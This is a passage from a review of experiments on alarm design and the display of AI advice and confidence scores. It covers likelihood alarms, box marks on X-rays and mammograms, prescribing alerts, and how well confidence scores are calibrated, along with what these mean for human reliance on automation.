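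With one alarm level, students responded to three times as many alarms as probability matching would predict. The scoring probably explains some of this. Responding only displayed the engine readings, while students lost three points for ignoring a true alarm. For someone who read the engine data correctly, checking an alarm was worth an average of 0.54 points and ignoring it 0.28. Response rates therefore depend on what people lose by responding as well as on how often the alarm is true, so a rate from one experiment may not apply to a workplace where responding has different consequences.

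Clark and Bustamante gave 40 students similar flying tasks and varied how often the engines failed. Likelihood alarms made the students' decisions more accurate, especially when failures were rare. This is encouraging because most real dangers are rare.

In both experiments, the alarms that were more likely to be true could also look or sound more urgent. Human factors researchers use the term "urgency mapping" for making an alarm seem as urgent as the situation is. People respond more often to alarms that seem urgent, so the red circle and high tone may have contributed to the students' behaviour. Bustamante and Bliss thought this unlikely to matter much, because earlier research had found that predictive value had a much stronger effect than perceived urgency.

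Urgency and likelihood can also conflict, so operators can again confuse risk with confidence. Students in a laboratory can learn what the colours represent within minutes, because there is only one kind of fault and the researcher explains it. This is harder for a nurse who uses several systems with different colour codes.

In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) tested 60 students on two linked faults, one of which could make the readings for the other misleading. Half of the alarms were true. When the alarms had two levels, 90% of the "Alarm" messages and 10% of the "Warning" messages were true. Students scored 0.92 at choosing which alarms to investigate with two levels and 0.47 with one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. That gain was almost guaranteed, because a single-level alarm didn't help them tell true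 alarms from false ones before they opened the readings. It is more telling that two levels also helped them diagnose the faults after opening the readings. Their score rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the one with misleading readings.

However, the students tended not to respond to low-level warnings. In one condition, they often skipped the readings for the first fault after a warning. They then had more trouble judging the alarm for the second fault because they didn't know whether the first had occurred.

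### Do people ignore the lowest level?

Wiczorek and colleagues had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals and decided whether to repair containers of the finished product. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and the students had only the alarm to help them tell which. The study compared three versions of the alarm, which had one, two or three levels of alert. Each version flagged 68 containers. The numbers of true alerts below are calculated from the predictive values.

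| Version | Alert | Number | True | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

People ignored the lowest level, almost completely when there were three levels. At these rates, people choosing at random within each level would make about 36 errors with one level, 23 with two and 19 with three. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs.

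The students lost two points for every wrong decision, whether it was a missed fault or a needless repair. With one alert level, responding to every alert would have produced 40 errors and ignoring every alert only 30, so the cry-wolf effect reflected good strategy rather than carelessness. Ignoring the yellow alerts in the three-level version was also correct. In a plant where a miss was more than about five times as bad as a needless repair, people should respond even to yellow alerts, but the experiment cannot show whether they would.

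An earlier experiment in the same simulator let some participants click once to see data that showed conclusively whether an alert was correct. Participants without this option responded to about 70% of single-level alerts. With two levels, they responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones. Among participants who could check, the single-level group checked 92% of alerts. The two-level group checked 92% of yellow alerts but only 37% of red ones, and repaired the containers for the remaining red alerts without checking. These two groups made equally few errors, but the two-level group got more of the other task done. Levels may therefore save time without preventing errors when operators can verify alerts easily, though few real checks are as quick or conclusive as the one in this experiment.

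The same Berlin laboratory then tested whether the low-level alerts were useful. In a new group of 60 students, some used a single-level alarm with a stricter threshold, which raised only 34 alerts, about 69% of them true. These students all made the same number of errors, which suggests that they followed the alarm every time, both when it raised an alert and when it didn't. They missed fewer faults than users of any other version, even though the alarm itself missed more. Ten of the 14 students with the three-level alarm ignored most of its lowest-level alerts, in effect using it as the stricter alarm. Two levels were not significantly better than one this time.

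The result suggests that alerts people will ignore anyway may do harm by making them ignore others. But the stricter alarm missed about 7 of the 30 faults, compared with 1 for the original, and an operator with no other evidence will miss those too. That may be acceptable for a fault that soon produces a stronger signal, as a patient's slow deterioration might, but it would be hard to defend for a fault that gives only one warning. A designer could also move the weak alerts to a list that operators read when they have time, though the experiment did not test this.

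### When extra levels made no difference

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots got no clear benefit from a second level of alert. They detected conflicts no better overall than with a single level, and in the first experiment their steering error was about 7% higher, with most of the increase coming from visual alerts. In a dissertation with four experiments on similar cockpit alerts, Colcombe also found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a system that gave more false alarms.

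Part of the reason may be how the alert defined its middle level, which covered aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, although only 3 miles counted as a conflict. The pilots could see on their own display that these were close calls, so the middle level may have given them little new information. The Berlin researchers have questioned whether an alert that indicates distance is a likelihood alarm.

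A more serious challenge comes from Bartlett and McCarley's dot-judging experiments, in which people made poor use of a 93% reliable aid. According to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on this research, participants performed about equally well whether the aid gave a plain verdict or a graded judgment. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley then changed how the aid presented its judgments, hoping that people would combine them better with their own, but the change made no difference.

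These findings are compatible with the successes of likelihood alarms, because the tasks differ. In the chemical plant task, participants had to choose which of 68 alerts to respond to, with only the likelihood levels to guide them. In the dot task, participants could see the evidence themselves, and the aid was nearly always right. Their main problem was giving the aid's advice too little weight, and a more detailed message did not correct that. A radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI's opinion is closer to the dot task, while a nurse with 20 alerts and time to check five is closer to the chemical plant task.

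### From student volunteers to drivers

Experiments on students can show that changing an alarm changes behaviour, because the researcher holds everything else constant. But students' response rates are a poor guide to those of professionals. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear operators may make decisions quite differently. The students also lost only a few points for a mistake, and they faced a danger every minute or two, whereas a real operator might wait months for one. Frequent dangers keep people alert and make more of the alarms true, so these experiments probably understate how badly people respond to alarms in real workplaces. But fear of blame could make professionals respond to more alarms than students do.

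Two driving studies from March 2026 used more natural tasks. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed young drivers short dashcam clips of near-collisions. In the first experiment, 46 drivers reported whether the hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps warned of the hazard in 80% of the clips, and the system missed it in the rest. The beeps still made drivers faster at every timing tested, even when they came 100 milliseconds after the hazard began. The earliest beeps, half a second before the hazard, cut response times by about 400 milliseconds but reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

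In the second experiment, half of the clips had no hazard, so a beep could be false. One group of drivers heard beeps that were true 80% of the time, and another heard beeps that were true half the time. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without warnings. The statistical evidence favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy. The 80% group seems to have ignored the beeps, although probability matching would predict that people use a warning that reliable, and the 70% threshold suggests that it should help them.

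False alarms may not be the only reason. In the first experiment every clip contained a hazard, so a beep could only signal when it was happening. In the second, the drivers also had to decide whether there was a hazard at all. They were watching closely and found more than 90% of the hazards anyway, so the beeps could help only a little. A tired driver or one on the phone might have benefited. Song and Wolfe also point out that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, while simulator studies in which drivers kept responding had eight or fewer. People may tolerate a certain number of false alarms, whatever proportion of the alarms are false. They are also more forgiving when they can see what triggered the alarm, such as a pedestrian who stops at the kerb, and a few seconds of video may not show this.

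Weibull and colleagues tested far fewer alerts on a broader group, 80 drivers aged 19 to 85, in a half-hour simulator drive. Each driver received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of them false, and the study measured how long the driver then delayed the vehicle. At the first true alert, drivers who had not yet had a false one delayed it by 1.6 seconds on average, and those whose first alert had been false delayed it by 8.5 seconds. By the third alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, too close to tell apart, so one true alert largely reversed the effect of an initial false one.

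The delay also depended on the form of the alert, averaging 3.4 seconds for a spoken alert and 5.4 seconds for the same words on the dashboard. The researchers had used pilot tests to make the visual version seem as urgent, credible and clear as the spoken one, so the difference probably arose because drivers were looking at the road and noticed the voice sooner. That advantage might shrink after many spoken alerts for vehicles that never came, but the researchers could not test this with only three alerts in half an hour.

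## Experiments that compare prominent and secondary placement

Besides the spoken and dashboard alerts in the driving study, researchers have compared ways of presenting factory warnings, combat aids, control-room alarms, X-ray results and prescribing advice. Most of these experiments are small. Some moved the machine's verdict closer to the evidence, some moved a confidence signal closer to the verdict, and others showed the verdict only after a click.

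### Merging a signal with what the operator is judging

In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students sorted items in a simulated production plant. They judged each item from a visual display, with help from a yes-or-no warning. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it was to the display.

The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the warning's validity. However, they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment and found merged ones the hardest to ignore.

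*Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001) describes a related experiment in which a green cue for "safe" or a red cue for "danger" appeared before the numbers that people had to judge. Participants learned to ignore worthless and weak cues and relied only on highly valid ones. This suggests that people can discard a poor signal more easily when it is separate from the evidence, although the two experiments used different tasks, which may also explain the different results. The mere presence of the separate cues still changed how willing participants were to take risks.

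Displaying an aid's reliability together with its output can also help. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian military research on a rifle-mounted aid intended to reduce friendly fire. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed, so the soldier needs to know how reliable the aid is. In a comparison published in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson displayed this reliability either together with the identification or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together. People also told targets apart better when a graphic visibly degraded as reliability fell.

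The two results are compatible because Meyer merged a verdict with the evidence, while the Canadian researchers merged a confidence signal with a verdict. The students who received worthless warnings would have done best to keep the verdict and the evidence apart, but a soldier has to combine the confidence signal with the verdict to know how much to trust the verdict. Both results fit the proximity compatibility principle and suggest that a confidence signal belongs beside the advice it qualifies, even in a system where the advice should be kept separate from the evidence.

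The separated version in the Canadian experiment still kept the reliability information in view, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when designers hide it. Bryant also reports how people relied on the aid, which is a different measure from how many friendly soldiers they shot.

### Tiles, lists and diagrams in a control room

A nuclear control room has too many alarms to put them all in the best position. In the first few minutes of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and some important ones were outside the operators' direct view. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports a test of alternative ways to present alarms in a full-scale simulator in Norway. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials, half of them with complex faults.

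The study compared three displays. The first gave each alarm its own tile in a fixed place, which lit up when the alarm was active. The second combined some tiles with a scrolling list of messages. The third built the alarms into diagrams of the plant, so that an alarm about a pump appeared at the pump. The researchers also compared listing less important alarms on separate screens with hiding them until an operator asked for them, which is a form of metadata placement.

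Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. The displays made little difference to the state of the plant, the crews' performance or their workload, and any effect usually depended on how complex the fault was. The researchers concluded that no flaw in the experiment had hidden larger effects. They attributed the small differences to the good design of all the alarm systems, the other information available in the control room, and operators changing where they looked to make up for each display's weaknesses. However, six crews are too few to rule out moderate differences, and because every crew succeeded, the experiment could not show that one display was safer than another.

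The operators liked the tiles because important alarms were easy to find and always in view. They used the lists to learn the order of events and the exact readings, but stopped using them when many alarms arrived at once. They were reluctant to scroll and disliked having alarms on pages they couldn't see. The diagrams made it easier to understand how an alarm related to the equipment, but some alarms were hidden in lower-level screens.

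The operators preferred to have minor alarms hidden rather than shown in a separate list. They said the low-priority list rarely contained anything useful, could distract them, and might be mistaken for the main one. But they did not want minor alarms removed altogether, because they used them to confirm what had happened.

These preferences suggest that the best place for a signal depends on when the operator needs it. Early in a disturbance, operators wanted to see immediately which alarms were active and where, while later they wanted details and were more willing to look for them. An AI system could likewise keep its warning in view and put the supporting details in a panel. The control-room study offers only weak evidence that this would prevent errors, because the preferences did not lead to measurable differences in performance.

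### A box on a chest X-ray

An AI that reads medical images can give one result for the whole image or mark the suspicious spot. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested both with six radiologists at one American hospital. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, in sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

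In the first session the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the top right-hand corner of each image, and the experimenter also read the result aloud. They believed they were testing three AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every result in advance. The results were identical in all three sessions and wrong for 12 images, labeling four with cancer "Normal" and eight without cancer "Abnormal".

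The three AI sessions differed in two ways. In one session, the radiologists believed the hospital would delete the AI's results, and in the other two, they believed it would keep them. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". The radiologists never saw how confident the AI was about a particular image.

The analysis left out one radiologist, who had partly guessed the purpose of the study. For the 12 images with wrong AI results, the other five had these error rates:

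| | Cancers missed when the label was "Normal" | Needless follow-ups when the label was "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, results kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results misled the radiologists in every version. All the increases in error rates over the first session were statistically significant except the rise in needless follow-ups with the box, which narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.052). The radiologists' ratings of their own confidence barely changed between sessions, although their error rates changed a great deal.

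Compared with the label alone, the box reduced misses from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). Needless follow-ups fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). When the AI was right, the radiologists did better with any version of it than without it, and they found more cancers with the box than with the label alone. The box therefore seems to have made correct results more helpful without making wrong ones more harmful.

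The reduction in misses is encouraging but amounts to only two or three readings, because five radiologists reading four images make 20 readings per session. The session with the box also always came last, after the radiologists had seen each image three times and practised working with AI. The sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists probably remembered few images, but practice could still account for some of the improvement.

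The AI's "Abnormal" labels were also correct much more often than they would be in screening. Of the 49 images labelled "Abnormal", 41 showed cancer, a positive predictive value of 84%. If only 1% of patients had cancer and the AI had the same hit and false alarm rates, about 5% of its "Abnormal" labels would be correct. Radiologists who saw a false box on nearly every marked image might start to ignore the boxes or order many more needless scans.

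The radiologists saw the same labels in both sessions, but in one they expected the hospital to keep the AI's results and in the other they expected it to delete them. When they expected the results to be kept, they ordered more needless follow-ups (86.0% compared with 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI seems legally safer when a record of any disagreement exists. If so, keeping a record can influence a decision even when nobody consults the record while making it. The participants faced no real lawsuits, so the effect in practice may be larger.

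### Visible and checkable

The radiologists made no more errors with a box drawn on the evidence, and probably made fewer, even though Meyer's result suggests that the box should make a wrong AI harder to ignore. This may be because a box also shows the reader what to check.

A signal is visible if the operator sees it without looking for it, and checkable if it leads the operator to evidence that could show it is wrong. The word "Abnormal" in the corner of an X-ray is visible but hardly checkable. A radiologist who doubts it has to search both lungs, and finding nothing does not prove the AI wrong, because it may have detected something subtle. A box narrows the claim to one spot, so the radiologist can look there, recognise a blood vessel or the end of a rib, and reject the result. Meyer's merged warning was more visible than the separate one but no easier to check.

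This explains why the box helped radiologists find cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and it would explain the reduction in needless follow-ups if that reduction was real. It does not directly explain why radiologists missed fewer cancers on images the AI had labeled "Normal", because those images had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the marked images and left them more attention for the rest. The radiologists may also have learned to trust the "Normal" label less after seeing boxes in obviously wrong places. The experiment cannot separate either explanation from the effect of practice.

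Marking suspicious spots doesn't stop readers from relying on the absence of a mark. In an earlier mammography study that Bernstein and colleagues describe, one group of readers had software that marked possible cancers and another group did not. For cancers that the software failed to mark, 21% of readings with the software were correct, compared with 46% without it.

A luggage-screening experiment gives cleaner evidence on location. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared a green circle around a suspicious item with a green border around the whole image. Both were easy to see, but only the circle showed screeners where to look. Screeners' reliance on the aid was closer to ideal with the circle. Making the aid more reliable also helped them when it used the circle but made little difference when it used the border, perhaps because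 the border still left them to search the whole image.

The circle apparently also helped people learn. When Goh took the aids away, people who had used one did better than a control group that had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent longer looking at the target itself, which may have helped them recognise such items later. The circle also carries a risk of attentional tunnelling, as with the "highway in the sky", because people may more easily miss a second weapon outside it.

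Access to the evidence is of little use if checking it takes too much effort. The software in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* interrupted participants with an alert as soon as they entered a drug that it classified as unsafe. The alert named the problem and linked to a standard drug reference, where they could confirm or refute it. Participants still followed false alerts more than half of the time. A radiologist can check a box on an image at a glance, but to check an alert and keep the drug, these participants had to open the reference, read it and enter a reason, which took more effort than removing the drug.

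Being able to check an AI's output mostly protects operators against false alarms, because a system that misses a danger usually gives them nothing to check. A display could reduce this problem by showing which areas or conditions the AI had examined and where its view was poor, but none of these experiments tested such a display.

### Signals that wait for a request

Radiologists were using software to mark possible cancers on mammograms long before the current generation of AI. The software usually shows its marks after the radiologist has read the image alone. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, by Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, describes a Dutch research group's system that keeps the marks hidden until the radiologist selects a spot on the image. The software then shows its finding at that spot, if it has one, with a score for how likely the finding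 is to be malignant.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared this system, which shows marks on request, with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 cases twice, once with each system. In the session with ordinary marks, they recorded their findings before and after switching the marks on, so the study also measured how well they did alone. Their score, roughly the average share of cancers they located while keeping false positives below 20%, was 0.57 without help, 0.57 with ordinary marks, and 0.62 with marks on request.

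A reader who asks about a spot, instead of being shown a mark, has already noticed something and wants help deciding what it is. The software's false marks elsewhere never appear, so they cannot distract the reader or reduce the reader's trust in the software. But the software also cannot point out a cancer that the reader has overlooked. The result suggests that the readers' main difficulty was judging suspicious spots rather than noticing them.

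However, the significant result (p = 0.009) came from comparing marks on request with no help, so it doesn't establish that marks on request were better than automatic marks. The on-request system also provided a score for each finding, and the score may have helped more than hiding the marks until they were requested. According to Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, the researchers attributed the potential benefit to the combination of the two. Also, 80 of the 200 cases contained a cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in real screening.

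Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested rarer cancers, using students who had learned to recognise them in a short training session. In each condition, a student viewed 1,000 mammograms, 100 of them with a cancer. Red boxes appeared on some images as follows:

| | Cancer inside the box | Cancer outside the box | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
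| Box | 60 | 20 | 225 | 305 |
| No box | – | 20 | 675 | 695 |

Only about 20% of the boxes marked a cancer. In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared automatically with the image or stayed hidden until the student had answered and asked to see them. The automatic boxes led to fewer misses (26% compared with 32%) but more false alarms (30% compared with 17%).

At these rates, automatic boxes would find about 6 more cancers and cause about 117 more false alarms in a set of 100 cancers and 900 healthy cases. They would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer was more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that trade in cancer screening, but it would be a poor one for a system whose false alarms send armed police to a school.

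The students asked to see the boxes on only 34% of images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer. This mostly explains both results, because students who did not ask could not benefit from a correct box or be misled by a false one. When they did ask and saw a false box, they made more false alarms than students who saw such boxes automatically. People probably ask when they are unsure, which is when a wrong answer can mislead them most.

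In the second experiment, every student saw the boxes, either immediately or after giving a first answer. Delaying the boxes reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. The effect varied with the accuracy of the box:

- When the box marked the cancer, students missed 11% of cancers with a delayed box and 6% with an immediate one. Having committed to an answer, some of them apparently stuck to it.
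- When the box was in the wrong place, students with a delayed box missed significantly fewer cancers.
- When the cancer had no box, the timing made no clear difference.

The benefit of delayed boxes in the wrong place is hard to interpret. Students reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so a student who believed a misplaced box was marked correct if there was a cancer elsewhere. They spent about half a second on their second answer, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, which is too little time for a careful new search. Kunar thinks they probably trusted that the software had found something they had missed. A woman recalled for the wrong spot might still receive a diagnosis, but the display would not have helped anyone read her mammogram.

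Kunar recommends showing the marks to every reader after a first look, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires readers to view the image alone first. This procedure resembles the one for automatic marks in Hupse and colleagues' study, where the marks did not improve reading. The findings don't strictly conflict, since Kunar compared delayed marks with immediate ones, while Hupse and colleagues compared automatic marks with unaided reading. Delayed marks could be better than immediate marks and still no better than none. Some eye-tracking evidence also suggests that people search less thoroughly on the first look if they know that software will check the image afterwards.

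The participants were students hurrying through thousands of images, so the results may not apply to radiologists. In the first experiment, Kunar had to discard 14% of the data because answers came too fast or too slowly. But the low number of requests is probably not peculiar to students, because Hupse and colleagues also noted that their readers made limited use of the system.

### Blocking the task

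*Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) tested prominence more directly, using prescribing software. In the study, 24 junior doctors each completed 30 simulated prescribing tasks. For each task, the software randomly gave them a blocking (interruptive) alert, a non-blocking alert or no alert.

Both kinds of alert reduced prescribing errors. The odds of an error were 11.6 times lower with a blocking alert than with no alert, and 3.2 times lower with a non-blocking alert. Odds ratios can sound larger than the difference in error rates, but the difference here could still be very large for a change in presentation. If doctors made errors in half of the tasks without an alert, these ratios would imply errors in about 24% of tasks with non-blocking alerts and 8% with blocking ones.

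The doctors in this experiment would have seen about ten blocking alerts each, in a quiet setting with no other patients waiting. A hospital doctor may see that many in a day and learn to dismiss them, which only trials in working hospitals can measure. The main result also combines all prescribing errors, so it gives little indication of how often a blocking alert would lead a doctor to abandon a correct prescription. Scott and colleagues provide strong evidence that doctors respond to blocking alerts, but weaker evidence that the alerts would reduce errors overall in a system with many false alerts.

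Pop-ups did much worse in a simulation reported in *How the presentation of patient information and decision-support advisories influences opioid prescribing* (Hussain, Nelson and colleagues, 2020). Twenty-four trainee doctors prescribed pain relief for four simulated patients. Half used a conventional design that put the patient's opioid prescription history in a table in a separate tab and showed safety advice in pop-ups just before they placed an order. These doctors overrode 45 of the 47 pop-ups.

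The other half used a design without pop-ups. A notice with a shortcut appeared when the patient had an opioid history, and a graph of that history appeared beside the order as soon as the doctor considered an opioid. The software also suggested safer drugs while the doctor was still choosing. Two pain specialists, who did not know which design each doctor had used, scored the resulting prescriptions an average of 4.85, compared with 3.94 for the conventional design. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the doctor's specialty accounted for about twice as much of the variation in scores as the design did.

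The results of the two prescribing studies conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who overrides a general caution about opioids may already have considered it, so an override is not necessarily an error. Hussain and colleagues changed the timing, wording and format of the advice as well as its forcefulness. Advice may work better before people have made up their minds than after they have finished a prescription, so the result does not show that pop-ups are worse than quiet advice. Scott and colleagues changed much less, so their study is the better guide to the effect of forcefulness alone.

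The more useful finding from Hussain and colleagues is that doctors were more likely to open the separate tab containing a patient's opioid history when the display included a notice and shortcut. Two of the four patients had such a history, which was highly relevant to the decision and one click away. For these patients, doctors with the conventional design failed to open the tab 58% of the time. With the notice and shortcut, doctors failed to open it 8% of the time for one patient and 27% for the other.

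The students in Kunar's study asked for the boxes on about a third of images, and the doctors opened the tab about two-fifths of the time. If operators opened a details panel at those rates in the 1,000-case example, they would see only 6 to 8 of the 18 true flags. The rates come from very different people and tasks, so they don't predict how often a targeting analyst or a nurse would open a panel. They do show that people often don't use information that they have to request or open.

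### Placing the confidence score itself

Most of these experiments changed the position of a verdict, a warning or background information, but a smaller number changed how people learned about the system's confidence. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an AI aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also had a continually updated display of its confidence.

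Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The live display could show them which advice to doubt, unlike a single figure for overall reliability.

None of the experiments described here compares a prominent AI confidence score with the same score stored as metadata. The combat study is the closest, but its separated version remained in view. McGuirl and Sarter compared a live confidence signal with no such signal, so they tested the benefit of the information rather than its position. Hupse and colleagues hid a score until the reader asked for it, but they hid the AI's finding as well. To fill this gap, researchers could give two groups the same advice and the same scores, with the scores beside the advice for one group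 and hidden until clicked for the other. They would record how often people opened the hidden scores, and count misses and false alarms separately for right and wrong advice.

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for a prominent confidence score rests on separate findings that pilots made better decisions when they could see a live score and that people often fail to open panels and tabs. Hiding an informative score would therefore probably waste much of its value. These findings are less relevant to a poorly calibrated score, which could do more harm on the main screen than in a panel.

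In the table below, "overall" marks a result that combines cases of right and wrong advice.

| Study | What changed | When the advice was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | Warning merged with the judged display or apart from it | Students made less than ideal use of valid warnings | Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when merged |
| Bryant | Reliability shown with the identification or apart from it | Overall: more appropriate reliance when together | – |
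| U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Alarms on tiles, in lists or in diagrams | Overall: little difference in performance | – |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Box added to the label | More cancers found | Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7%; no clear change in needless follow-ups |
| Bernstein and colleagues | AI results kept or deleted | Both versions better than no AI | More needless follow-ups when kept; no clear difference in misses |
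| Goh | Circle around the item or border around the image | Overall: reliance closer to ideal with the circle | – |
| Hupse and colleagues | Marks and scores on request or automatic marks | Overall: only marks on request improved on reading alone | – |
| Kunar | Boxes automatic or on request | Fewer cancers missed with automatic boxes | More false alarms with automatic boxes |
| Kunar | Boxes immediate or after a first answer | Misses were 6% with immediate boxes and 11% with delayed ones | Fewer misses with delayed boxes; similar false alarms |
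| Scott and colleagues | Blocking or non-blocking alerts | Overall: odds of an error 3.6 times higher with non-blocking alerts | – |
| Hussain and colleagues | Separate tab and pop-ups, or cues and a graph during ordering | Overall: slightly better prescriptions with cues and a graph | – |
| McGuirl and Sarter | Live confidence or overall reliability only | Overall: fewer stalls with live confidence | Pilots more often reversed a response that was not working |

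## Experiments on whether showing AI confidence improves decisions

The flight instructors benefited from seeing an aid's live confidence, but later experiments on AI advice have had more mixed results. A confidence score usually changes which advice people accept. Whether it makes their decisions more accurate depends on how well the score separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and on whether people can do better than the AI when its confidence is low.

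### A score compared with no score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test with 72 online workers. The workers read eight facts about a person from US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 cases alone, then chose between their own answer and an AI's. Half the workers also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, as a number out of ten. The researchers checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

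Without the score, workers chose the AI's answer about equally often whatever the AI's confidence. With the score, they chose it much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. Workers who saw the score but not the AI's answer, and so had to decide blindly whether to hand over a case, followed the same pattern. Instead of a score, nine other workers saw a chart of how each fact had influenced the AI's answer. They did not become selective in this way, though nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

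Workers who saw the AI's confidence score used it sensibly, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of workers who got the AI's help without the score. On average, workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. With only 36 workers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain from showing the score.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, report a more favourable result from 108 people who answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with an AI's suggestion, then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, participants who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. Accuracy rose significantly among the 18 people whose support was a display of confidence levels. However, the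 display included their own confidence as well as the AI's, and they always saw it on their third attempt at a question, so the AI's score may not explain all of the improvement.

### When people and the AI struggle with the same cases

Zhang and colleagues think the confidence score failed to improve accuracy because the workers and the AI found the same cases hard. Workers could tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but their own answers to those cases were no better than the AI's. When the score was high, they seldom disagreed with the AI anyway, so trusting it more changed few answers.

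To see how much this overlap matters, suppose an AI judges 100 cases and has high confidence in half of them. Two people each judge 65 of the cases correctly, but they make mistakes on different ones.

| | Right when AI confidence is high (50 cases) | Right when AI confidence is low (50 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48 | 27 | 75 |
| Person who struggles with the same cases | 40 | 25 | 65 |
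| Person who struggles with other cases | 25 | 40 | 65 |

Both people follow the AI when its confidence is high and rely on their own judgment when it is low. The first person gets 73 cases right, fewer than the AI alone, and the second gets 88. The AI and its confidence score are the same for both, so a designer cannot judge the value of the score without knowing what the operator is good at.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by withholding marital status from it and telling the workers they had done so. This made no significant difference, but withholding marital status lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point, so knowing it gave the workers little advantage. A nurse who has just spoken to a patient may know something far more important that the AI does not.

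### Scores that are too high or too low

In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, three groups of 42 people worked with equally accurate AIs that differed only in average stated confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

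When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the AI's benefit. Those with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Only 26% of the overconfident AI's users and 29% of the underconfident AI's users noticed the problem, and most of the others thought the stated confidence was about right.

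In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told new participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters recognised the problem. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so they did no better overall. They had lost trust in its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. Correcting inaccurate confidence scores before operators see them therefore seems better than warning operators about them.

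Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested a much larger distortion. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label rating the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right only about 26% of the time.

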